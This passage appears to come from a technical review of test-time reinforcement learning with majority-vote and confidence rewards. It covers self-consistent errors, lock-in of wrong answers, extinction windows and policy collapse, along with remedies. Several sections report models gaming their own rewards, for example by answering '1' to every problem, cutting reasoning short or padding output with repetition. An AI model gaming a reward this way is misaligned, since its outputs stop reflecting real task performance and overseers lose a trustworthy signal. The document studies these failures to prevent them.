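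Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The two results are compatible because the legal test offered a short list of tempting options and counted only the models that had failed, whereas Tan and colleagues used free-text answers and included questions that the second model got right. A second model is probably a better check on open questions than on multiple-choice ones.

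Another cause is a misread question. Every rollout starts from the same prompt, so a misleading detail can mislead them all in the same way. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added red herrings to problems from a graduate economics exam and found that they did the most damage on problems the models had rated as easy. The way a model receives text can also cause errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) discusses counting the letters in a word, which is difficult for a model that receives "DEEP" as the tokens "D" and "EEP". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, counts letters reliably. Its better procedure fixed an error that more votes from a model without that procedure would not have fixed.

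Sometimes the model can find the right answer but does so less often than it makes a particular mistake. Wu, Tan and colleagues report in *Beyond Majority Voting* that correct solutions often form a "logical minority" in complex reasoning. This is plausible where a shortcut leads many rollouts to the same wrong number and only a few take the extra step that avoids it. In Ma and Zhang's data, the correct answer appeared among the 16 rollouts for 43% of the wrong votes (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%).

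For the other 57%, no method of choosing among the 16 answers could have helped. The model may still have been able to produce the right answer, since an answer with a probability of 5% is missing from 16 rollouts 44% of the time. More sampling would often have turned it up, but it would still have lost the vote.

### Questions with several valid answers

So far each question has had one true answer. If a question has several valid answers, the consensus is wrong only when the most probable answer is not one of them. But valid answers can split the vote. If two valid answers have probabilities of 30% each and an invalid one has 40%, most rollouts are valid but the invalid answer still wins. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) proves that with up to $\ell$ valid answers, the vote can fail once $1/(\ell+1)$ of the votes are invalid, so a third can be enough when there are two.

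Voting can also produce wrong rewards when the winning answer is valid. Suppose three of eight rollouts give valid answer P, two give valid answer Q, one gives valid answer R and two are invalid. TTRL rewards only P. The pseudo-label is correct, but three of the eight rewards are wrong because the rollouts that gave Q and R should have been rewarded too. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MS-TTRL*, call the underlying problem the Frequency Conflict. A method without labels treats frequent answers as probably correct, but keeping a range of valid answers requires encouraging rare ones. Frequency doesn't show whether a rare answer is a valid alternative or a mistake.

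One task asks for an arrangement of stacked blocks that matches a given view from above, and a problem can have up to 27 valid arrangements. After TTRL on 100 such problems, Qwen3-1.7B gave a valid answer 99.9% of the time on 29 new ones. But 27 attempts per problem recovered only 9% of the valid arrangements on average, because the model kept giving essentially the same one. That is fine for a user who needs any valid arrangement, but it is a serious fault in a tool meant to list every hypothesis that fits some data.

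Rewarding the two most frequent answers instead of one does not solve this. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on the block task, with extra reward for rarer answers, accuracy fell to 22%, and with the top three it fell to zero. Their own method, MS-TTRL, takes frequency out of the judgment of correctness:

1. The model checks each distinct answer eight times by reasoning backwards from it to the conditions in the problem.
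2. An answer that passes at least seven checks counts as correct, and one that passes four or fewer counts as wrong and earns nothing. An answer in between earns its pass rate as a partial reward.
3. Among the answers that count as correct, rarer ones earn more. With eight rollouts, an answer that appears once earns 1.7 and one that appears five times earns 1.06.

On the block task, this raised the share of valid arrangements recovered from 9% to 28%, while accuracy stayed at 99%. Phi-4-mini, another small model, gave valid answers only 10% of the time after TTRL, but 78% after MS-TTRL. Self-checking thus gave the models information that counting answers did not, presumably because checking an arrangement is easier than producing one. This is consistent with the argument about A and B, which concerns only the answers. A model whose checker shares its misconception would still gain nothing.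 On a set of mathematics problems that ask for numbers with a stated property, MS-TTRL recovered 44% of the valid answers, compared with 34% for TTRL, but the untrained model recovered more than either.

### Tasks with nothing to count

On open-ended tasks, every output may be different. If a user asks an agent ten times for a report on a company's accounts, the agent writes ten different reports, and a program that compares whole texts puts each one in its own group and finds no majority. All ten may still quote the revenue for the wrong year, which is a wrong consensus about one claim.

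Grouping answers by meaning helps when they are short. Tan and colleagues treat two answers as equivalent if each implies the other. Long reports rarely pass that test because each contains something the other leaves out, and a looser test could group a true report with a false one. Voting on individual claims is more workable, but it requires deciding which claims matter, and the most common version of a claim can be false, just as the most common number can.

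Rewarding a model's confidence instead of counting votes does not avoid the error, because the model can be nearly as confident in a false answer it repeats every time as in a correct one. Tan and colleagues tried to detect mistakes using the probability that a model gave its own answer. The method scored 0.65 to 0.86 on errors that varied between samples, but 0.46 to 0.63 on self-consistent errors, which the model repeated across samples.

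## How training makes a wrong answer permanent

If a model with fixed weights gives the wrong answer A 60% of the time and the correct answer B 30% of the time, it will keep producing B at that rate, and a user or a verifier can still find it. Training on the majority vote gradually eliminates B, because each update makes A more common and therefore more likely to win the next vote.

### What one round does to the odds

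He and colleagues calculate what one round of this training would do if it ran to completion. They fix the reward, so that every rollout with the current majority answer earns 1 and every other rollout earns 0. They then look for the policy with the highest expected reward, after subtracting $\beta$ times its KL divergence (here in natural logarithms, not bits) from the policy at the start of the round. This problem has a known solution:

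$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Before the rescaling, the formula multiplies the probability of each majority rollout by $e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves the others alone. If $p$ is the majority answer's share of the probability, its odds therefore grow by the same factor:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

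If a wrong answer starts with a share of 0.40 and $\beta = 1$, each round multiplies its odds by about 2.72. The first round raises the odds from 0.67 to 1.81, which is a share of 0.64. A second round brings the share to 0.83 and a third to 0.93. The other answers shrink in proportion. If the correct answer started at 0.30, it falls to 0.18, then 0.08, then 0.03. At the start, 94% of groups of eight rollouts contain the correct answer at least once, and after three rounds only about 25% do.

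The factor depends heavily on $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$ it is about 22,000, and a single completed round would raise the share from 0.40 to more than 0.9999. Real training takes one gradient step, then samples again and recomputes the reward before the round is complete, so the formula gives the direction in which the share moves and an upper limit on how far it moves.

It also matters that the KL penalty is measured from the policy at the start of each round. If it were measured from the original model throughout, as in standard GRPO, the ideal share with $\beta = 1$ would stop at 0.64. So a strong penalty tied to the original weights would prevent lock-in, while a weak one, or none, would hardly slow it.

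He and colleagues then prove that the majority answer's share converges to 1 if the majority answer stays the same from round to round and each step covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the ideal update. Without the second condition, the share could rise at every step and still level off at, for example, 0.7. In the limit, all the probability lies on rollouts that end in the first majority answer, and those rollouts keep their original proportions to one another. The model can therefore keep varying its wording and reasoning after it has settled on one answer.

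As a check, He and colleagues trained on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per update. On each problem, the answer that led at the start stayed in the lead throughout. Its share of the rollouts rose from between 7% and 15% at the start to 18% to 40% after 10 updates, 80% to 91% after 20, and 98.5% to 99.8% after 50.

The large number of rollouts probably helped the leading answer stay ahead. In their other experiments, He and colleagues use eight rollouts and describe the resulting majority as reasonably stable. But an answer with a 13% share is missing from about a third of groups of eight, and some other answer then earns the reward. The theorem describes a question that already has a clear favourite well, but it doesn't establish which answer wins when several are close.

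### Twenty-five problems trained one at a time

A theorem about shares leaves open whether training on a question ever corrects a wrong answer to it. He and colleagues drew 25 problems at random from MATH-500 and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of them separately, for 100 passes with eight rollouts each. They tracked the model's greedy answer during training. On 22 of the 25 problems, that answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more certain of it. The answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

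The reward in this study was the average log-probability of the tokens in a rollout, a measure of confidence, rather than a majority vote. This helps explain the three exceptions, because greedy decoding may not find the rollout with the highest average. On the two problems that training corrected, the greedy answer was wrong at first, but the most confident of the eight rollouts was usually right. Training therefore strengthened an answer that already tended to earn the highest reward. On the problem that went wrong, the most confident rollout alternated between right and wrong answers.

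In none of the 25 cases does the model appear to have corrected an error that its own reward supported. But the sample is small, and three changes in 25 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 31%. The study also provides little direct evidence about voting, where a correct answer would have to get the most votes rather than just be the most fluent attempt. Each problem also had its own training run, so updates on other questions could not help or interfere.

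### How GRPO treats a weak majority

If training cannot correct a false majority, it would at least be sensible to push less hard when the majority is thin. GRPO's advantages do not work that way. When a share $f$ of a group agrees with the pseudo-label, each agreeing rollout has an advantage of

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

Each rollout that matches the consensus label has a normalized advantage of about +1.29 when three of eight rollouts agree and about +0.77 when five agree, so training reinforces each matching rollout more strongly when the label is more doubtful.

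Yu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to the way GRPO gives each success more weight when successes are rare, which suits training with real labels. If an answer key shows that only three of eight attempts at a hard problem succeeded, those three are rare and reliable examples, so it makes sense to learn a lot from each. When the label comes from a vote and only three of eight attempts agree, the model is unsure and the label is more likely to be false.

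Fewer rollouts receive the stronger push, so the two groups push their majority answers upwards about equally hard in total (3 × 1.29 and 5 × 0.77 are both about 3.9). The standard deviation is 0.48 in both groups, so dividing by it does not separate them either. The division has more effect at the extremes. It doubles every advantage when 16 of 32 rollouts agree, and triples every advantage when only 4 of 32 agree. It is therefore more accurate to say that GRPO fails to discount weak majorities, and that it favours them only when they are very weak.

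Very weak majorities are common on hard competition problems. Yu and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each MATH-500 question from two small Qwen2.5 models and compared how often an answer appeared with how often it was right. Frequent answers were mostly correct and rare ones mostly wrong. Answers of intermediate frequency varied so sharply in correctness that frequency was of little use in judging them. Such an answer can easily win the vote when the model is undecided.

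To test how GRPO's normalisation affects training, Yu and colleagues replaced its advantages with fixed ones that did not depend on the size of the majority. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy after TTRL rose from 15.8% to 20.6% on AIME 2024 and from 73.0% to 75.0% on MATH-500. The gain was larger on the harder test, as expected if thin majorities were the problem, but 4.8 points on AIME is fewer than two questions. When they added fixed advantages to a version of TTRL that already left out answers of intermediate frequency, average accuracy over three tests rose by 0.9 to 1.5 points for each of three models. Both changes are part of their remedy, DDRL. The normalisation thus seems to do some harm, though not much. These whole-test scores don't show on how many questions the model locked into a wrong answer because of it.

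The same formula heavily penalises minority answers once a majority has formed. Suppose seven of eight rollouts share a wrong answer and the eighth is correct. The correct rollout gets an advantage of −2.65, the most negative value possible in a group of eight. By then, the policy also seldom produces the correct answer.

### The extinction window

The experiments described so far tracked single problems or scores for whole tests. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked every question during ordinary TTRL runs on three models, with 64 votes per question. They then looked back at the questions on which accuracy had fallen by the end and those that had stayed wrong throughout.

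For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, the correct answer won the vote on these questions about 58% of the time at the start of training and almost never by the last third. Lin and colleagues call the early period, when the correct answer can still compete, the "extinction window". It lasted for roughly the first third of training on MATH-500 and closed sooner on the harder AIME questions.

Part of this fall comes from selecting questions that ended wrong, because the correct answer will have done better earlier on such questions. The selection doesn't explain why the correct answer started so well, or why, as Lin and colleagues report, questions whose accuracy had fallen seldom recovered later in the run.

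A drop in the flip rate, the share of questions whose majority answer changes from one training step to the next, can be a warning sign that needs no labels. The flip rate rises early, while answers are still competing, and then drops as the votes settle, before test accuracy declines. For Llama, 41.1% of samples were correct while the flip rate was high, but only 3.3% were correct after it had dropped. With 64 samples per question, 3.3% is about two correct samples against a large wrong majority. The flip rate also drops when a model settles on the right answer, so it can't show by itself whether the majority is right. TTRL-Guard, the method Lin and colleagues propose, combines it with other signs to decide which updates to weaken or skip.

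The damage depended strongly on the model. On MATH-500, Lin and colleagues counted 53.8% of questions as degraded for Llama and only 0.2% as newly learned. The figures were 13.8% and 0.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 0.8% and 0.4% for Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B was largely unharmed because it reliably solved 74.4% of the questions before training, which left few wrong majority answers to reinforce.

Llama's figures are hard to reconcile with its test score. Its degraded questions lost 63 percentage points of accuracy on average. If they make up 53.8% of the test, they alone should lower the overall average by about 34 points, and in the paper's breakdown no other group gained enough to offset that. Yet Llama's pass@1 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Lin and colleagues attribute the rise to questions the model could already solve, but they report a slight fall in accuracy for that group. Perhaps the two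 measurements used different samples or settings. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the claim that TTRL degraded accuracy on half of the questions deserves less trust than the finding that votes flip for a while and then stop.

### A race between close answers

Lin and colleagues detect during training when the window closes. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, November 2026) describes training on a question as a race between its two leading answers, and calculates beforehand how likely each answer is to be ahead when the window closes.

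A model gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. The gap between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so answers with shares of 41% and 39% are 0.05 apart. Suppose a group of eight rollouts gives A four times, B three times and C once. In the simplest version of the update, which subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, A's logit rises by 0.25 times the step size $\eta$, B's falls by 0.19 times $\eta$ and C's by 0.06 times $\eta$. If the next group gives B four times and A three times, A and B swap changes, and the gap between them returns to its original size.

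While A and B are close, chance therefore moves the gap back and forth. There is also a steady drift towards whichever is ahead, because the more probable answer wins more of the votes, and the drift strengthens as the gap widens. At some point no likely run of luck can reverse it. Hwang and colleagues show that for small steps the probability that the initial runner-up wins the race is approximately

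$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

Here $\zeta_0$ is the initial gap, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\bar\sigma$ is a constant for the noise of the votes, calculated from the group size and the starting probabilities. When the two leading answers together hold 80% of the probability and each group has eight rollouts, $\bar\sigma$ is about 0.46. With a step size of 0.01, an answer at 39% then has a 14% chance of overtaking one at 41%. If the shares are 38% and 42%, the chance is about 1.5%.

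Larger steps make the outcome depend more on luck. With a step size of 0.1, the runner-up's chance of winning rises from 14% to about 37% in the first case and from 1.5% to about 25% in the second. Small steps are normally the safe choice in training, but here they make the initial favourite more certain to win, even if it is false. Large steps help the runner-up equally whether it is correct or false.

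The winning answer usually takes the lead for good well before the outcome is obvious. In a simulation in which the runner-up won 30% of the time, the leader changed for the last time in nine out of ten runs long before the typical run locked in. Someone who waits for high agreement before looking at a question will usually be too late to influence the result.

### How shared weights shift the race

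The formula assumes that training can move each answer's logit separately. In a real network, all the logits depend on the same weights, so changing one also changes the others. Answers ranked below the top two lose most votes, so training lowers their logits. If A's logit is tied to theirs more closely than B's is, A's logit falls too.

Equal probabilities then no longer give A and B equal chances of winning. In one example from Hwang and colleagues, A needs a probability of about 41.7%, against B's 38.3%, to have an even chance. If A's lead is smaller than that, B is still more likely to win. The effect matters in practice, because a version of the law that ignored it fitted their experiments only if they assumed that the training steps were 12 to 40 times larger than they were.

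Updates on other questions also move the gap. Hwang and colleagues trained sets of up to 64 questions together and calculated how much of the push on each question's gap came from its own votes. The share was 80% in sets of two, 24% in sets of 16 and 8% in sets of 64. As one would expect, the initial leader won less often in sets of 64, on 68% of questions, compared with 83% when each question had its own training run.

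A wrong answer can lose some of its hold without being corrected. These were multiple-choice questions, and those trained together ended on the same letter more often than those trained separately. Since the letters have nothing to do with the content, some of the shift must have come from a common drift towards particular letters. The main objection to the argument against unchecked updates depends on a separate question, whether updates on other questions tend to favour correct answers.

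Shared weights may also explain why a correct answer can lose after an early lead in Lin and colleagues' data. If the model trains on one question alone and the correct answer wins 58% of the early votes, that answer should usually win under the race formula. In a run with hundreds of questions, however, most of the change in the model's answer to one question comes from updates on the others, so an early lead offers less protection.

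### Tests on multiple-choice questions

Hwang and colleagues tested their predictions on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They chose 500 questions for each of three models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning, and training changed only a LoRA adapter. In the main experiments, each run trained the model on one question until any letter reached a probability of 95%, which counted as lock-in.

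Before each run, the researchers measured how a small change in the adapter would move the ten logits. They then simulated the training 2,000 times, assuming these effects stay constant, and stored the predictions before the real training began. They scored the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. The simulations scored 0.149 for the smaller Qwen model, 0.143 for Llama and 0.117 for the larger Qwen. A statistical model that used the starting probabilities scored 0.066 to 0.084 worse, even though it was fitted to the actual outcomes.

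So the model's state before training contains a good deal of information about which answer it will settle on for each question. The predicted probabilities were somewhat too extreme for the two small models and not extreme enough for the larger one. On a minority of questions, a third letter also became a contender, and the formula for two leading letters failed. Hwang and colleagues could identify most of these cases in advance, and the full simulation handled them well.

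Training sometimes overturns a false majority, but it did so less often when each update used more votes. When the leading letter was wrong and the runner-up was right, the correct runner-up won 19% of the smaller Qwen model's runs with groups of four rollouts, 15% with groups of eight or 16, and 12% with groups of 32. Larger groups reduce the noise in the vote, and the correct answer's chance of winning came mainly from that noise.

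Hwang and colleagues found that once a question had locked in, it stayed locked in. They trained on 14 sets of 64 questions with each of two optimisers (the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes) and continued for 300 steps, even after every question had been decided. No other answer overtook the winner on any of the 1,792 decided questions.

When one answer has a probability of 95%, all eight rollouts agree in about two-thirds of groups, and a unanimous group produces no update. Another answer earns the reward in at most about one group in 5,000, because it has to appear at least as often as the favourite. In the remaining groups, the vote raises the favourite's probability further. Updates from other questions could in principle displace the favourite, but in these runs they never did.

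These experiments were much simpler than the work of an agent that writes code or browses the web. The answers were single tokens from a fixed list, the largest model had seven billion parameters, and the training left out the KL penalty and the limits on step size that many real systems use. Hwang and colleagues leave free-form answers, long reasoning and larger models as open questions. With long reasoning, many different rollouts lead to the same answer, and the effects of shared weights are much harder to measure beforehand. The basic feedback should still occur, since it needs only a vote and a reward for agreeing with it, and Lin and colleagues saw votes flip and then settle in models that wrote out their solutions.

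### How permanent the damage is

"Permanent" here means that more training of the same kind will not undo the result. A developer who has kept the original weights can still restore them.

Correcting the updated model is harder. Suppose someone later supplies true labels, but the probability of the correct answer to a locked question has fallen to 0.1%. A group of 32 rollouts then contains that answer only about 3% of the time. In all other groups every reward is zero, and the model learns nothing about that question. Before the lock-in, when the probability was 30%, almost every group would have contained the correct answer. Training on written examples of the correct answer doesn't depend on what the model samples, so it avoids this problem, but someone has to write the examples.

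Lock-in on one question also takes repeated updates on that question. In He and colleagues' four test problems, the leading answer still had less than half of the probability after ten updates and reached 98% only after 30 to 50. TTRL makes 80 passes over a set of AIME questions, which is enough for lock-in, but a deployed agent may meet a particular question only once, and a single update will rarely lock in its answer. If the agent makes the same mistake on many different tasks, though, each task's update reinforces that mistake.

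## Policy collapse: when outputs degrade across tasks

Unlike lock-in, which affects one question at a time, policy collapse is a fall in the variety or quality of a model's outputs across tasks while the training reward stays high or rises. In an extreme case, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,400 competition problems, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote. After 1,200 steps the model answered 1 to every problem, alongside stray words such as "espionage" and "drained", and still earned the full reward because its rollouts agreed.

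A policy that gives the same answer to every question has perfect agreement, so it already earns as much reward as it would by solving the problems. Shafayat and colleagues therefore expect long training to produce such a policy whenever a fixed answer is easier to learn than the task.

### How collapse differs from similar failures

A model can have a wrong consensus on many questions without collapsing. When He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems with false majorities, its accuracy on other problems still improved. Collapse can also start from correct majorities. In Ding's simulations in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), the majority answer was initially correct on 80% of the questions. When the training set had enough questions, the majority answers all drifted to the same answer, and accuracy fell to chance. The false majorities there resulted from the collapse,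 since most majorities had started out correct.

Forgetting is a loss of skill on tasks outside the current training. *SPINE* (Wu, George and colleagues, 2025) reports a mild example, in which Qwen3-1.7B trained on GPQA gained 27 points on that test but lost 1.6 points, or eight questions, on MATH-500. The model's outputs had not collapsed.

A model can still be able to solve problems after its outputs collapse. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. Asked how much sucrose is needed for a solution of a given strength, the model correctly works out 68.4 grams but gives 0 as its final answer. It also derives the right formula for the top speed of a wheel, and again answers 0.

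The similar term "model collapse" usually refers to the decline of models trained on text that earlier models generated, which Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024. Ding points out that this decline happens over generations of models, whereas policy collapse happens to one model during one training run. Model collapse also needs no reward. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own text, but that alone doesn't cause policy collapse. When Shafayat and colleagues based the reward on the true answers, the model kept improving even though it trained on its own rollouts.

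### Accuracy rises, then falls

He and colleagues tracked this process in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using the same collection of about 17,000 problems. Each step used 64 problems with eight rollouts each. On three competition tests outside the training set, accuracy at first matched or exceeded that of a run trained with true answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while test accuracy and the share of correct rewards fell.

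They then varied the settings to test whether better engineering would prevent the fall. The number of updates per batch made a large difference. When each batch is split into many small updates, the later updates use rollouts generated before the earlier ones changed the policy. With the smallest possible updates, the model collapsed within 20 steps. One update per batch was the most stable setting.

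More votes also made the model collapse sooner. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts per question and within 220 with 16, but did not collapse during a full pass over the data with eight or fewer. A larger vote gives a more stable pseudo-label, so training pushes the model more consistently toward whatever answer the majority favours. A KL penalty with $\beta = 0.005$ delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

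Even with the most stable combination of settings, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes over the data. He et al. conclude that collapse is a fundamental limit of rewards that come from the model itself. The evidence for this is strong for this model and these problems, but weaker as a universal claim. Another of their models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already trained on worked solutions from a much stronger model, kept a reward accuracy above 80% throughout its run.

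Larger models do not seem less prone to collapse. Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed sooner than the 1.7B version, and Shafayat and colleagues saw Qwen3-14B-Base collapse on the same problems.

### Five rewards and the ways they fail

He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with five different rewards and tuned the settings for each. In the formulas below, $T$ is the number of tokens in a rollout, $\pi_t$ is the model's next-token distribution at position $t$, $y_t$ is the token drawn there, and $U$ is the uniform distribution over tokens.

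| Reward | Formula | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 1 if the answer matches the majority, otherwise 0 | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}(U \,\Vert\, \pi_t)$ | Gradual decline |
| Probability | $\prod_t \pi_t(y_t)$ | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(\pi_t)$ | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log \pi_t(y_t)$ | Repetition |

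Majority voting scores only the final answer, so a rollout gets no extra reward for being short or repetitive. Self-certainty rises as the model's distribution moves further from uniform, which He and colleagues consider a gentler pressure than maximising probability directly. Neither reward led to collapse within one pass over the data.

The probability reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, so every extra token lowers it. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 20-token response gets a reward of about 0.12 and a 100-token response gets about 0.00003. The model can therefore raise its reward greatly by leaving out its reasoning, whether or not the answer is right.

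He and colleagues suggest averaging the log-probabilities to remove this bias. But that average is the trajectory-level entropy reward, which a model can raise by adding predictable text, especially repetition. The same applies to token-level entropy. Suppose 100 tokens of reasoning have an average entropy of 1 bit, for a reward of −1. If the model then repeats a sentence for another 300 tokens at 0.02 bits each, the average falls to 0.27 bits and the reward rises to −0.27.

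The formula doesn't fully determine how a model fails. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 programming problems. They left out majority voting because two correct programs can look very different. They tested four confidence rewards, including self-certainty and both entropy rewards. All four increased repetition and shortened the average response from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 by step 100, while a run with rewards from real test cases stayed at about 5,300.

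This model started with very long reasoning and probably raised its average confidence by cutting the passages where it was unsure, although an average does not in itself favour short text. Self-certainty, one of the two mildest rewards in the mathematics experiments, did worst on code. Its accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, fell to 9.3% by step 200. With token-level entropy as the reward, accuracy reached 16.6% at step 30, slightly above the 15.4% that the run with test cases reached at step 100, but then also declined.

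Jin and colleagues found that training raised the model's confidence in both correct and incorrect programs. The gap in confidence between the two groups shrank, so confidence became a worse reward as training continued.

They also tried to repair the damage with 40 steps of training on real test cases. The self-certainty model reached 15.1% accuracy when this training began from step 50, about the same as training from scratch, but only 12.0% when it began from step 105. However, a model trained on token-level entropy for 105 steps recovered to 14.8%, so the damage is not always hard to reverse once real rewards are available.

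When Jin and colleagues trained directly on 279 test problems, the decline still happened, but more slowly. But He and colleagues saw no collapse from majority voting on sets of 128 problems or fewer.

### The Model Collapse Step

He et al. use how long a model takes to collapse as a metric. Their Model Collapse Step is the step of majority-vote training at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. Accuracy falls that low only when nearly all rollouts agree on false answers, because otherwise some rewards would be correct by chance.

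The measure is meant to show how well a model's confidence tracks correctness. If the answers a model favours are mostly right, most of its early updates strengthen correct answers, so it should take longer to collapse. It should also benefit more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers. He and colleagues tested this on seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, and those that collapsed later did gain more on AIME 2024 from ordinary training. The step at which a model collapsed also predicted these gains better than a common alternative, the difference between the model's success rates in 256 attempts and in one before training.

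With settings chosen to cause collapse quickly, the seven models collapsed after between 14 and 195 steps. The seven runs used about 1.19 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.66 billion for ordinary training. The test is therefore a way to choose a model before a run that needs much more compute, though seven models are a small sample. Step counts are comparable only between runs with the same settings, because the number of rollouts and the size of each update affect how soon a model collapses.

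He and colleagues define reward accuracy by comparing each reward with the one a true answer would have given, so measuring it requires true answers, although they list it as needing none. Someone without labels would have to watch for a substitute, such as the vote reward reaching 1, but that can also happen when training succeeds.

A model may also collapse later because it starts out more certain of its answers, even if they are no more accurate than those of a model that collapses sooner.

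### Why questions collapse together

A model could in principle lock in a different answer to every question. Ding explains why it may settle on the same answer everywhere. The explanation starts from $N$ questions with two possible answers each. The log-odds of the first answer to question $i$ are

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

where $u_i$ affects only that question, $v$ affects all of them, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly. In a language model, $v$ could be a preference for a certain number or format. If each vote uses three rollouts, training changes the log-odds on average by

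$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle, \qquad F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the first answer and $\langle F\rangle$ is the average of $F$ over all questions. The first term moves each question towards its own favourite answer, and it shrinks as $N$ grows because each question gets a smaller share of the training. The second term moves all questions in the same direction, and it doesn't shrink because every question contributes to it.

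If half the questions favour each answer, the second term starts at zero. But the votes are random, so one answer eventually gets a small surplus, which shifts every question slightly towards it. While each question's favoured answer has a probability below about 79%, this shift strengthens the pull on questions that already favour the answer with the surplus and weakens the opposite pull on the rest, so the surplus grows. Above that level, the effect reverses and the surplus shrinks towards zero.

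The result depends on which happens first. Either the questions become confident in their own answers, or the shared shift becomes large enough to carry them all to one answer. With more questions, each takes longer to become confident, so the shared shift has more time to grow. Collapse becomes likely above roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 \ln(F^\star/F_0)}$$

questions, where $F_0$ is the value of $F$ at the starting confidence and $F^\star \approx 0.096$ is its maximum. Ding obtained the constant 2.6 from simulations. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and favourites at 62%, the formula gives about 510 questions, and the simulations gave 536. If the favourites start at 67%, the threshold doubles to about 1,020. In the simulations, models whose favourites started above 79% never collapsed.

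Ding also tested the idea on a small transformer that learned to decide which of two groups of three digits has the larger sum. The network never collapsed when it had no parameter that could push all answers the same way, but it did when Ding added one. This is good evidence about the cause, but the theory predicted collapse poorly. One network that started with almost no undecided questions, and so seemed safe, collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding also did not test the formula on a language model, where one question can affect another in many more ways. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, in runs of 600 steps, He and colleagues found that the threshold lies between 128 and 512 problems.

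### Ways to prevent or delay collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the model collapses. In Shafayat and colleagues' main experiment, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at nearly the same point on every test. Correct answers to 1% of the training problems, about 170, were enough to find that point.

They also tried fixing the pseudo-labels before training, using votes from the original model. This kept training stable and gave similar accuracy. Some of the fixed labels were wrong, but they could not change as the model's answers became more uniform. Fixed labels do not prevent collapse if the rollouts are fixed too. When He and colleagues made 1,024 updates from a single set of rollouts and labels, accuracy on all three tests fell to zero.

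Shafayat and colleagues prevented collapse for three passes by training on only the easiest third of the problems. This worked even when they chose the problems by how strongly the model's answers agreed, which needs no labels. The result fits Ding's theory, in which questions where the model strongly favours one answer do not amplify a shared shift. But the vote reward soon levelled off at about 0.9, so the model had little left to learn from, and longer training might still have ended in collapse.

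Wu and colleagues change which tokens the update affects. When they ran TTRL on GPQA, the vote reward quickly reached 1.0 and the responses became much shorter. They attribute the collapse to updating every token equally. Most tokens in a solution are nearly certain given the ones before them, while a few decide where the reasoning goes next. Their method, SPINE, makes three changes to TTRL:

1. It updates only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each response, which they call forking tokens.
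2. It penalises forking tokens whose entropy lies below the 10th percentile or above the median for that response.
3. It applies the KL penalty only at forking tokens, measured from the original model.

With Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy on GPQA was 9.1% before training, 29.9% after TTRL and 36.0% after SPINE. The responses shortened only slightly. On MATH-500, the model's accuracy rose from 71.6% to 79.9% with TTRL and 81.4% with SPINE. Across GPQA and two sets of questions about images, TTRL averaged 27.6%. Updating only the forking tokens raised this to 30.8%, and adding the entropy limits raised it to 34.0%.

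GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. A starting score of 9.1% suggests that many responses contained no readable answer, perhaps because they hit the 3,072-token limit. Some of the improvement over the untrained model therefore probably comes from finishing within the limit. The comparison between SPINE and TTRL is more informative, though each result comes from a single random seed.

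SPINE's entropy limits also move with the model because they are percentiles of token entropy in the current response. If the entropy of all the tokens falls, the limits fall too. Only the KL penalty ties the model to its original state. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can still reinforce mistakes when the consensus is consistently wrong. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, similarly notes that several refinements of majority voting reduce this problem but still base the reward on the model's own answers.

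### Signs that need no labels

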